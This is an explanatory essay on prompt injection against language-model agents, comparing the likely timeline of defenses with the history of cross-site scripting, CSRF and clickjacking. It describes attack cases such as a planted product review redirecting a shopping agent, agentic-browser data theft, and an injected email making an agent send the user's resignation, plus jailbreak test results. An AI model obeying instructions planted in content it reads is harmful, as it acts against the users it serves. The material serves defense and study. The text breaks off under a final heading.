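# How long prompt injection defenses may take, judged by the history of web security

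## What prompt injection is and how its mitigation could be dated

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model, a program that takes in text and responds with text. The attacker plants an instruction in something the model should only read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if the user or the developer had given it. The attack got its common name in September 2022, and by December 2026 it still had no complete defense. In June 2026, Poireault reported from a security conference that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" (*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

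Cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and clickjacking are similar to prompt injection in that they all use a visitor's browser against the visitor. For each, we can date when someone noticed the flaw, when a browser maker shipped a protection, and when most sites had it. Those dates are a starting point for estimating how long a widely deployed defense against prompt injection may take. To use them, we need to be clear about what the attack is and which date counts as the fix.

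### One stream of tokens

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as browsing, sending email or paying. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to find and buy a well-reviewed kettle for under $50. The agent's developer has given it standing instructions to keep to the budget and ship only to the saved address. The agent opens a product page with thirty reviews, one of them written by an attacker. Among ordinary remarks about the kettle, that review includes a sentence telling AI shopping assistants to order a different kettle from the attacker's store.

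The developer's software joins the standing instructions, the customer's request and the text of the page into one input. A tokenizer splits that input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the end, and repeats. When the output is a tool call, such as an order for a particular item, the software carries it out.

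This procedure does not enforce any distinction between the customer's sentence and the reviewer's. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a conventional model a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The word "buy" therefore enters as the same vector whether it comes from the request or the review, and the model must infer from context whether it is part of an instruction or part of the text to be read. A processor, by contrast, can refuse to execute memory that the operating system has tagged as data, whatever bytes it contains.

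Developers do label the parts of the input with special tokens that mark where a user's message or a tool's output starts, and model makers attach rules to these labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool output, which is how the kettle page would arrive, had "No Authority", and the model was to ignore instructions in it unless a higher-ranking source had delegated authority to it. But a model learns such a rule in training as a tendency, and no separate mechanism checks each token against it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully follow the spec. A later edition, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also describes wanted behavior.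 *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives some direct evidence that the style of a passage can override its role label inside a model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the labels for different roles, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which label a passage carried. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. That average was 83 percent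 with every label removed and 85 percent with the entire conversation relabeled as user text. In the relabeled version, the classifier gave the same passages only a 2 percent probability of being user text.

One conversation with one fairly small model is weak evidence on its own for a general claim. Ye and colleagues found stronger evidence in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where it measured the most. This does not mean that the attacker's review would usually work. In a separate test by the same researchers, plain injections in a web page succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model but one. Current models mostly ignore such crude instructions, but they do so by habit, and an attacker can look for wording that the habit does not cover.

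ASIDE, a design by Zverev and colleagues, builds the distinction between instructions and data into the embedding. The model uses a token's ordinary vector *e* when the token comes from an instruction and *Re* when it comes from data, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. The software that assembles the input decides which version applies, so no wording in the data can change it. After ordinary fine-tuning, with no training on attacks, the average success rate of injections fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. The missing separation is therefore partly a design choice that engineers can revise. But the model still follows some of the instructions in the data, even though every data token carries a mark that can't be forged, because the mark is one more input to a learned computation.

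### Direct and indirect injection, 2022–2023

If the customer types something meant to override the developer's rules, for instance to get a discount that the store does not offer, the injection is direct. The attacker is the user, and the developer bears the loss. The kettle review is an indirect prompt injection, because it is in content that the model fetches and its author never talks to the agent. The victim is a user who did nothing unusual. Indirect injection resembles the web attacks more closely than direct injection does, and it is the form that matters most for agents.

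The direct form was discovered first. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, found that text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for classification could contain instructions that the model followed, and he reported this privately on May 3, 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Further examples followed the next day and ideas for mitigation on May 19, but Preamble did not publish the correspondence until September 22. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), Cefalu explained that Preamble published it then because the flaw was already in the news and people were exploiting it.

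Riley Goodside had first publicized the attack on September 11, in demonstrations on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained a contrary order, and GPT-3 followed the order. It did so even after he added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an outside account, also dates Cefalu's private report to May and Goodside's public one to September. On September 15, users hijacked a GPT-3 bot that posted cheerful replies about remote work (AI Incident Database, *Incident 352*). Hundreds of people joined in, according to a news report in the database, and the bot shut down.

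The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection one day after Goodside's posts. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) took the name from SQL injection, an attack on programs that build database commands by pasting a user's text into them. The attacker writes text that ends the pasted part early, so the database runs the rest as a command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for a prompt that would separate instructions from user text in the same way, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the model architectures of the time. Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, was still looking for an equivalent at the end of 2025. Its *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025) traced the whole family of flaws to the mixing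 of control signals with content, going back to the telephone network, which could be controlled with a 2600 Hz tone that any customer could whistle.

In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect injection and published the first systematic study of it, *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once a model retrieves documents by itself, processing an untrusted document is like running untrusted code. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page a user had open. Text on that page could steer the assistant even when it was invisible to the user. They also described how an email containing an injection could make an assistant steal data or, like a computer worm, forward the same email to others.

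### What the web attacks have in common with it

A browser fetches pages from many sites, runs the scripts they contain, and often has several sites open at once. Sites recognize a returning visitor through cookies, small pieces of text that a site gives the browser and the browser sends back with later requests to that site. Cookies usually keep the visitor logged in, so whoever controls the browser's requests can act as the visitor.

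The main barrier between sites is the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops a page from one site from reading the content of another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address. The browser determines it from where the page came from, and nothing written on the page can alter it. The policy restricts reading but still lets a page do many other things, such as make the browser send a request to another site or display another site's page inside a frame.

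Each of the three attacks gets past the policy or around it:

- Cross-site scripting (XSS) gets the attacker's script into a trusted site's own page, where it runs with that site's origin.
- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) has one site make the visitor's browser send a request to another, with the visitor's login attached.
- Clickjacking puts a real site's page, made invisible, in front of or beneath a decoy so that the visitor clicks something unseen.

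In CSRF and clickjacking, the browser is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using authority they lack themselves. The shopping agent fits this description because it can spend the customer's money and it reads text written by the reviewer, who has no authority to spend it. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, relays the security researcher Johann Rehberger's account of the typical harmful sequence, in which an injection turns an agent into a confused deputy, which then calls a tool without a person confirming the step. XSS resembles prompt injection in another way, because in both the machine treats text that should be content as something to execute.

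### Six milestones

None of these attacks has a single fix date. A usable timeline needs separate milestones, defined so that they apply to both browsers and agents.

| Milestone | On the web | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Someone describes the flaw in a dated record, public or private | The same |
| Naming | Someone publishes the name that later becomes standard | The same |
| First platform defense | One browser or framework ships a protection that stops the standard form of the attack | One model or agent product ships such a protection |
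| Support in all major browsers | The last of the widely used browsers ships it | The last of the leading model and agent vendors ships it |
| Wide deployment | It protects most of the sites at risk | It protects most of the agents at risk |
| Measured fall in harm | A count repeated by the same method drops and stays down | The same |

A platform defense is built into the shared layer, so applications don't each have to invent their own. It can be opt-in, working only where a developer switches it on, or default, working unless someone switches it off. Every browser can support an opt-in defense while most sites remain exposed, so support and wide deployment need separate rows.

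Even the early milestones can be disputed. Willison later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining "prompt injection" on May 13, 2022, four months before his own post in September. The time from first notice to naming is therefore either 10 or 132 days. The September date is more useful for measuring what came afterward, because hardly any developers could have acted on the earlier post.

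The first platform defense could be misdated in a different way. When Willison wished for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, a reader pointed out that OpenAI already sold one, a version of GPT-3 for editing text. Injections placed in its data input still worked. Anyone who dated the defense by the appearance of this feature would conclude that engineers had solved the problem before it had a widely known name. For this reason, a protection must stop at least the standard form of the attack to count in the table.

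The gaps can be much longer late in the timeline. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat XSS and SQL injection. That was surely true for a site he built himself, but dating when visitors were safe across the millions of sites that other people built would require a later date. Fixes for macros, the small programs that people can embed in office documents, were similarly spread out. Microsoft took several steps that could each be counted as the fix. According to CERT.at, it introduced a document format that cannot contain macros, turned their execution off by default, and added signatures and warnings for files from the internet, while customers went on suffering infections for years.

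A reduction in harm is the milestone people care about most and the hardest one to put a date on. The number of reported flaws can rise while the average system gets safer, because there are more systems and more people testing them. It can also fall because attackers have found something easier to exploit.

### Forecasting from past cases

Reference class forecasting is a way to predict how long something will take from similar past cases, without first working out every step. The forecaster picks a set of these cases, called the reference class, uses the spread of their outcomes as a first estimate, and then adjusts it for known differences. For example, a homeowner planning a new kitchen would ask how long the neighbors' kitchens took before adding up the days in the builder's schedule. The method guards against the common error of planning only from a project's own steps, which leaves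 out delays that nobody can name in advance.

Three past cases allow only a loose first estimate. If prompt injection were a fourth case of exactly the same kind, each of the four would be equally likely to be the slowest. Prompt injection would have a one in four chance of taking longer than all three web attacks, a one in four chance of taking less time than any of them, and a one in two chance of landing in between. A web attack that never reached a milestone has to stay in the set as "longer than the time so far", since dropping it would make the record look faster than it was. More than four years have passed since September 2022, so for any milestone that prompt injection has yet to reach, it can no longer match a web lag shorter than that.

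Most of the disagreement is about the adjustment. Browser makers could base rules on a page's origin, which is always available to the browser. A language model has no comparable way to identify the source of text once the kettle review is in its input, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has argued on similar grounds that prompt injection may never have a fix of the kind SQL injection has. If that is right, the web lags are too short for any milestone that depends on the model itself. They may still be a fair guide to protections in the surrounding software, which can track where text came from and block an order.

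## Three views of how long it will take

Security engineers and AI companies disagree about how long a defense against prompt injection will take. Some expect the web's history to repeat, with a decade or more of partial fixes that slowly add up. Others think nobody will ever eliminate this class of flaw, so developers can only limit the damage. The third, more hopeful view is that a few AI companies can find attacks automatically and update all their users at once, which nobody could do for millions of separate websites. Several people hold two of these views together, which is consistent because the harm from a flaw can fall while the flaw remains.

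### A decade or more of partial fixes

Engineers at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, attacked several browsers with built-in agents and found familiar kinds of web vulnerabilities. "We're essentially starting the security journey over again," they wrote in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). In one attack, planted text made the agent copy parts of the user's chat into a web address and open it, which the engineers likened to XSS. In another, the agent fetched private data from a site where the user was logged in. The browser attached the user's cookies to the agent's request, as it does in CSRF.

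The engineers at Trail of Bits mainly recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents, so that an agent that has read pages from several sites cannot send any more requests. They gave no date for this and said it needs more research, but they called the problems "not insurmountable".

Eric Lawrence, who worked on Microsoft's browsers for years, looked further back in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), a post on his blog text/plain. Most computers keep code and data in the same memory, and web pages mix text with scripts. Both designs were convenient, but both led to injection attacks, and engineers responded by adding one protection after another. The protections for memory included marking data as non-executable, about 20 years ago. Those for web pages included XSS filters in Internet Explorer and Chrome, and Content Security Policy, an opt-in set of rules about which scripts a page may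 run. Lawrence admitted that he did not know whether a language model could keep instructions and data apart at all. His comparison therefore gives more reason to expect many partial fixes than to hope that they will eventually be enough.

SQL injection is the case with the clearest dates. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on December 8, 2025, that researchers first described it in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010. The harm therefore kept growing for more than ten years after the flaw became public. In the 2010s, attackers used it to breach Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, among others, according to The Record's report on the post. David C writes that a decade of such breaches led to better defaults and that the flaw is now rare in websites, though he gives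 no counts.

An older case suggests that even this may be too hopeful. In Windows 95, any program could change any file, and thousands of programs relied on that. Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* recounts how Microsoft and antivirus companies blocked viruses one technique at a time. The lasting fix was a different operating system, Windows NT, and moving everyone to its descendants took until the 2000s. Computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system in 1995, so most of that time went into migration. For AI agents, a secure design would also have to be invented, which would add to the time.

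### Never closed as a class

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote the post because he had noticed experienced web security people treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. He thinks this is dangerous, since it leads them to expect the same kind of fix.

An example from CERT.at shows why that fix works. A program looks up restaurants by pasting the name a user types into a database command, between single quotation marks. If someone types "Fred's Pizza", the apostrophe ends the name early and the database tries to read the rest as part of the command. With a parameterized query, the database works out the structure of the command before it receives the name, so it can compare the name with other names but can't interpret it as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that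 this depends on SQL having a strict grammar. English has no grammar that distinguishes an order to the reader from a quotation of someone else's order.

David C extends the point to XSS and buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighboring memory and the processor may run it as code. In each case the machine processes instructions and data differently, and a good fix enforces the difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The current remedies are to detect injections, train the model to prioritize real instructions, and mark which text is data. He regards them all as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes, more carefully than his title suggests, that it is "very possible" that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterized queries mitigate SQL injection.

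He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In CSRF, the browser is the confused deputy, and a site can prevent the attack by requiring a secret value that only its own pages contain. A model has no comparable check, because it can be confused by ordinary text, which it has to read to do its job.

The advice to developers follows from assuming that some injections will succeed:

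- Tell developers and the people who own the risk that no product will remove it.
- Limit what the system can do with ordinary code outside the model, on the assumption that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call.
- Make attacks harder, for instance by marking outside text as data, but don't rely on blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly.
- Log inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failures may give them away.

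For the second step, David C borrows a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The shopping agent would lose the right to place orders as soon as it read a stranger's review. This would stop the attack on the kettle buyer, but it would also prevent the agent from buying a kettle after reading reviews. David C writes that if the remaining risk is too great for an application, that application may be a poor use for a language model.

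The comparison with SQL injection also understates the damage prompt injection can do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (January 2026), citing the NCSC, points out that SQL injection usually harms only the database, whereas an injected agent can do whatever its tools allow.

Ariel Fogel reached a similar diagnosis at the June 2026 conference that Poireault covered for Infosecurity Magazine, and warned that containment can fail too. Some companies give an agent a list of approved commands, but in some attacks the list helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel wants monitoring that can stop an agent as fast as the agent acts. He has a commercial interest in that remedy because he works for Pillar Security, which sells AI security, but his examples do count against simple forms of containment.

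Eric Rescorla edited TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic. In a July 2026 draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, he wrote that nobody knows how to defend robustly against prompt injection and that doing so may be infeasible with current architectures. Limiting an agent's actions can prevent it from leaking a file but not from giving a wrong answer. Rescorla's example is hidden text that tells an AI reviewer to praise a paper, which can do damage even if the reviewer has no tools. A researcher found such text in 18 papers in 2025.

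OpenAI agrees about the flaw itself. It wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is more credible because OpenAI sells the agent and would gain from promising more, but it also lowers the standard to which customers can hold the company.

### Faster than the web

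The same post by OpenAI contains the most detailed case for speed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The attacking model then revises the injection and repeats the test several times before settling on a final version. One such attack was an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

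OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks it had found and released it to every Atlas user. It is counting on better access to its own models than outsiders have, knowledge of its own defenses, and more computing power. It also expects the automated attacker to improve as the underlying models do. If OpenAI is right, agents that run on a company's servers will mostly avoid the long period the web went through, when each website had to repair its own code. However, outside attackers get better models too, and OpenAI does not make this comparison with the web or give a date.

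A public contest run outside the company gives some support. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison (2026), who had been skeptical of defenses since 2022, wrote in June that the result matched what he was seeing of the AI companies' efforts.

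Wen, who works on Google's security products, has more modest hopes. He told Wired, in an interview quoted by Second Thoughts, that the problem would be around for a while but that he hoped "the everyday user doesn't really worry about it that much". Email users reached roughly that point with spam, even though spam still exists.

The main doubt about speed is whether the loop's goal can be measured. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), a position paper on attacks against machine learning systems, argues that older research had a well-defined task to protect, such as classifying images, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task and its attackers can write anything. This is less of a problem for OpenAI's loop than for AI safety in general, since a program can easily check whether the agent sent a resignation letter, though it is harder to check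 whether an agent that read a slanted review gave honest advice about kettles.

### Public forecasts

An earlier prediction of fast progress failed. In June 2024, Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, said he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of that year because of a new training method. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model do something its maker forbids, a problem related to indirect injection. In *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), a market on the forecasting site Manifold, traders bet on whether three well-informed public figures would declare the problem solved by the deadline. In December 2024, with 95 traders, the market stood at 4 percent.

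A longer-running forecast comes from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defenses of AI systems. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, published about 30 questions and asked readers to answer with probabilities that he could check every January from 2026 to 2030. Someone turned one of them into a Manifold market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking and "prompt injection" attacks*. SOTA means state of the art, and an open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. In September 2025 the market gave these probabilities:

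| By January 1 of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2029 | 76% |
| 2030 | 83% |

To qualify, a model must have been out for a while, people must generally agree that it is hard to break, and no research paper may show how to break it. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the standard of comparison is software such as Linux or Chrome, which attackers do sometimes break. Taken at face value, the market's figures implied even odds that such a model would exist within a little over four years of the attack getting its common name. If no such model exists when 2027 begins, the same figures imply a 65 percent chance of one by January 2030.

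But only seven people had traded, with play money, and the probabilities look unreliable. The probability rises by 29 percentage points during 2026, 6 during 2027 and 19 during 2028, a pattern that is hard to explain. The question also excludes the main advantage that OpenAI relies on, because nobody can update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Specialists asked about a shorter period were more cautious. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers at a machine learning conference for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. Only one, Edoardo Debenedetti, mentioned defenses. Jagielski took the others' silence to mean they believed no bulletproof solution would arrive in 2025, either because none would exist or because companies wouldn't deploy it. Some respondents still expected little harm. Yiming Zhang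 guessed that damages would be less than $10 million by the end of the year, because people would not yet trust agents with enough access.

### Where the views part

The total time the web's fixes took matters less than which part was slow. If browser makers had good protections within a few years and the rest of the time went into getting websites to use them, AI companies could finish faster than the web did, because central updates would speed up adoption. Central updates would help much less if most of the time went into finding a protection that worked.

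People also disagree about what prompts security improvements. In David C's history of SQL injection, breaches came first and better defaults followed, and he fears a similar wave of breaches for AI. OpenAI says it is patching against attacks before criminals discover them. Lawrence, writing on text/plain, says competition works against caution, because each AI company gives its agents more power for fear that a less cautious rival will win the market.

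Whether a structural fix exists is partly a mathematical question, and two proofs from 2026 limit what such a fix can do. *The Defense Trilemma* concerns wrappers, which are filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. If a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave some unsafe prompts unchanged. This is because safe prompts can come ever closer to a prompt on the edge of what is safe, which is itself unsafe. The wrapper changes none of the safe prompts, so it can't suddenly change the one on the edge. The proof does not apply to a filter that may reject a prompt outright, and a prompt on the edge is only barely unsafe.

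The other proof, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), is broader and rules out perfect prevention in any model that represents instructions and data in the same way and doesn't enforce a separation between them. Such a model can't reliably recover where text came from, it lets untrusted text influence the computation that decides what to do, and no finite training can cover every rewording of an attack. The paper still recommends building models that do separate the two, and compares the task to fixing buffer overflows, which took decades of layered defenses and a move to safer programming languages. Schneier also predicted, in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), that someone would eventually separate the data and control paths. When he and Raghavan later warned that the problem might be unsolvable, they limited the warning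 to "today's LLMs" (quoted in Willison, October 2025).

A different objection is that separating instructions from data would not be enough, because the instructions in an email are legitimate when the user wants the agent to act on it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with 8,400 businesslike emails in pairs. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, and one of them asserted authority. Two detectors from Meta, given only the email, did about as well as chance at telling the paired emails apart.

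How long it will take also depends on the failure rate that people would accept. Carlini explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that if a defense works 70 percent of the time, an attacker should try four times. Four tries give a 76 percent chance of at least one success. Even the 6,000 failed attacks on Irarrázaval's assistant are statistically compatible with a success rate of 1 in 2,000, if all the attempts were about equally good. At that rate, a malicious page that a million agents read would hijack 500 of them. That would be unacceptable to a bank but probably acceptable to someone who uses an agent to summarize recipes.

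Finally, a defense helps only the users of companies that deploy it, and the companies differ widely. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI described a test of about 1,500 jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them. Hundreds worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across most questions in a dangerous subject, and each cost less than $300 to find. The test was relatively easy because it left out attacks that adapt to a refusal, but models from two of the four leading companies still failed it. Jagielski had concluded a year earlier that if only one company deploys a solution, the worst attack will happen on another company's system.

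## Cross-site scripting, from 1999 to today

Web developers have been trying to get rid of cross-site scripting (XSS) for almost 27 years. They have tried both approaches that people now propose for prompt injection: recognizing hostile text, and changing the software so that hostile text can't do anything. Recognizing hostile text failed repeatedly. Changing the software worked much better, but only on sites whose owners were willing to rewrite their code.

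### How text becomes script

A browser receives a page as text in HTML, a language in which angle brackets enclose tags. Some tags make words bold or show a picture, and one runs a script. Howard (2002), in *When Output Turns Bad*, describes a page that greets visitors by name and takes the name from the web address. If the address contains `name=Blake`, the server returns a page with "Hello, Blake" on it.

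Suppose someone changes the name in the address to `<b>Blake</b>`. The server pastes this into the page, the browser interprets the tags, and "Blake" appears in bold. Bold type is harmless, but whoever wrote the name has added code to the page. If they use a script tag instead, the browser runs their script with the site's origin. The script can then read the visitor's cookies for that site and send them to the attacker.

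The basic remedy is escaping, which replaces the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as text. The server sends `&lt;` for each opening bracket, so the visitor sees a name with brackets in it.

XSS takes three forms, depending on the route the attacker's text takes:

- Reflected XSS works as in the greeting. The site sends the text straight back to the browser it came from, so the attacker has to get the victim to follow a prepared link.
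- Stored XSS needs no such link, because the site saves the attacker's text and shows it to everyone who opens the page.
- DOM-based XSS happens inside the browser. One of the page's own scripts takes some text, often from the web address, and inserts it into the DOM, the browser's working model of the page. The attacker's text may never reach the server, so escaping there can't help.

The review that hijacks a shopping agent most resembles stored XSS. Gordon-Schlosberg (2000) used a customer review on Amazon to explain the danger to readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. An attacker could put a fake prize form in the review, and shoppers would enter their Amazon passwords because they would assume Amazon had written everything on the page.

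### From the first attacks to the CERT advisory

Attackers were putting code into other people's pages before the flaw had a name. Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, mentioned attacks on Hotmail and eBay. Marc Slemko (2000), a member of the Apache Software Foundation, replied on Bugtraq that these were stored XSS, an old problem that sites had largely dealt with. The new discovery was that a site was also vulnerable if it merely repeated a visitor's input back to that visitor, which far more sites did.

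Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009) traces stored XSS to the 1990s and reflected XSS to research in mid-December 1999. On January 16, 2000, a few of the company's security engineers exchanged six ideas for a name, including "Unauthorized Site Scripting" and "Fraudulent Scripting". By the next day they had agreed on "Cross Site Scripting".

*The origins of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)* (Grossman, 2006) traces the phrase to an attack from the mid-1990s. A malicious site could load another site in a neighboring frame and read it with JavaScript, the browser's scripting language, until Netscape introduced the same-origin policy. The Microsoft account gives more precise dates, so January 2000 is the better date for the naming of the flaw as people now understand it.

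The public learned of cross-site scripting on February 2, 2000, about seven weeks after the research. That day CERT (2000), a security response center at Carnegie Mellon University, published an advisory with four US government and military security teams. CERT gave users two options and warned that neither was a complete solution. Users could turn off scripting in their browsers, which would disable features many of them needed, or avoid "promiscuous browsing", for instance by typing addresses instead of following links.

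Developers had to do most of the work. CERT asked them to recode every page that their sites generated from input, so that no unwanted tags got through. It advised them to decide which characters to allow and check for those when producing the page, because trying to remove dangerous characters from the input would leave some risks unaddressed. Security experts already knew in 2000 that searching for bad input was the weaker approach. CERT also told server administrators to install patches from their vendors, since even a standard "404 Not Found" page could repeat an attacker's text.

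### Years of dismissal

CERT had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw maliciously, and some readers saw no reason for alarm. On February 3, Shockro (2000), a Bugtraq reader, asked, "there's nothing seriously harmful about this, am I right?" Slemko replied, "You are completely wrong," and explained that a script could steal a visitor's login cookie. Slemko added that vendors' patches would not be enough, because each site had to fix all the dynamic pages it had created itself.

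Many site owners didn't see that the advisory applied to them. Two days later, Slemko wrote that an attacker could steal accounts on at least half of the top ten websites. People at a couple of leading online stores had read the advisory, but "they didn't think it mattered to them". The developer Steve Bonisteel reported, in a message that Thompson (2000) forwarded to Bugtraq, that he easily found vulnerable sites after reading the advisory. He then found a related oversight in his own programs, which trusted the contents of cookies because he had assumed only he could have set them.

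Some experts still dismissed XSS in 2002. In *We Used To Laugh At XSS*, Sutton (2009) remembers a speaker at the 2002 Defcon hacker conference mocking the many XSS flaws that people were publishing. Sutton thinks the speaker was right at the time, because attackers were not using XSS for anything meaningful and users could avoid it by turning off JavaScript. But the flaw was already common. Howard, writing at Microsoft in July 2002, was hearing of one or two cases a day. One, on a single page of the company's Passport login service, had exposed Hotmail users' accounts.

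XSS did little real harm in 2002 because people were not yet doing much on the web that was worth stealing, so that was a poor guide to how dangerous it would become. Yiming Zhang's guess that prompt injection would do little damage in 2025 similarly relied on agents having limited access, a condition that stops holding as soon as people trust them with more.

The attack that made XSS famous came in October 2005. Samy Kamkar put a script in his profile on the social network MySpace that made each visitor's browser add him as a friend and copy the script into the visitor's own profile. By his account in Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, he released it just after midnight on October 4, and 13 hours later he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests. Granneman's *How to get 1 million MySpace friends* quotes a news report that Kamkar started with 73 friends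 and passed a million in under 24 hours. MySpace was then the fourth most visited site on the web.

Even the worm did not convince everyone. Varenhorst (2005) mistook it for a program that sent a friend request to each MySpace account in turn, and told another mailing list that it "isn't hacking at all". But the worm had made other people's browsers act without their consent, and a malicious author could have used the same method to read their messages.

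Sutton, writing after a similar worm hit Twitter in April 2009, attributed the change of opinion more to changes in the web than to any one attack. Turning off JavaScript was no longer practical, because nearly every popular site required it. A worm on a social network could also reach hundreds of millions of potential victims. Sutton thought educating developers had achieved little because new ones were arriving so fast, many using tools that let them build a site without knowing much about security.

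### Escaping by hand, then by default

For the first several years, developers had to protect each page themselves. Howard advised them to define valid input and reject everything else. That works for a US ZIP code, which is five digits, optionally followed by a dash and four more. Valid input is much harder to define for a comment or a profile in which users may format their text. Nordstrom (2000) wrote on Bugtraq that defining a strict syntax for information isn't hard, but that doing so for HTML layout is "a tricky issue".

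MySpace had this harder problem because it let users decorate their profiles with HTML. Its filter removed the word "javascript", but Kamkar got the word past it by putting a line break in the middle, which some browsers ignored. On his blog, Simon Willison (2005), who named prompt injection almost 17 years later, called Kamkar's explanation a "fascinating description of the holes in their HTML stripping algorithms".

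Escaping spares developers from deciding whether input looks hostile, but they can get it wrong too. The right method depends on where in the page the text will go. In one of Howard's examples, the server puts a visitor's name inside a small script that runs when the mouse passes over a picture. An attacker can end the name with a quotation mark and start a new command, so a filter for angle brackets would miss the attack. Slemko warned that if a page did not state its character set, a browser might guess the wrong one and read a harmless-looking run of characters as an angle bracket.

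The larger problem was that developers had to remember to escape text everywhere. Howard pointed out that a single flawed page exposes all the data tied to its domain. A team that escaped text correctly in 999 places out of 1,000 would still have a vulnerable site.

Template systems that escape text automatically removed most of this burden. A template is a page with blanks for the data, and the system escapes whatever goes into a blank unless the developer tells it not to, so developers no longer have to remember to do it. Django, a popular Python framework for building sites, has done this by default since version 1.0 in September 2008, and Ruby on Rails since version 3.0 in August 2010. Better systems also detect whether a blank is in ordinary text, a web address or a script, and escape the data accordingly. Like a parameterized query in a database, a template separates the developer's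 structure from the user's text.

Automatic escaping helped old sites only after someone rewrote them to use it. Developers also had to turn it off wherever they wanted to display a user's formatting, and it didn't cover scripts that changed the page later, inside the browser. In *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy*, Janc, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) write that templates that escape automatically help developers avoid mistakes, but that bugs inevitably get through in complex applications. Google had paid outside researchers over $1.2 million in the previous two years for reporting XSS flaws in its products.

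### Filters in the browser

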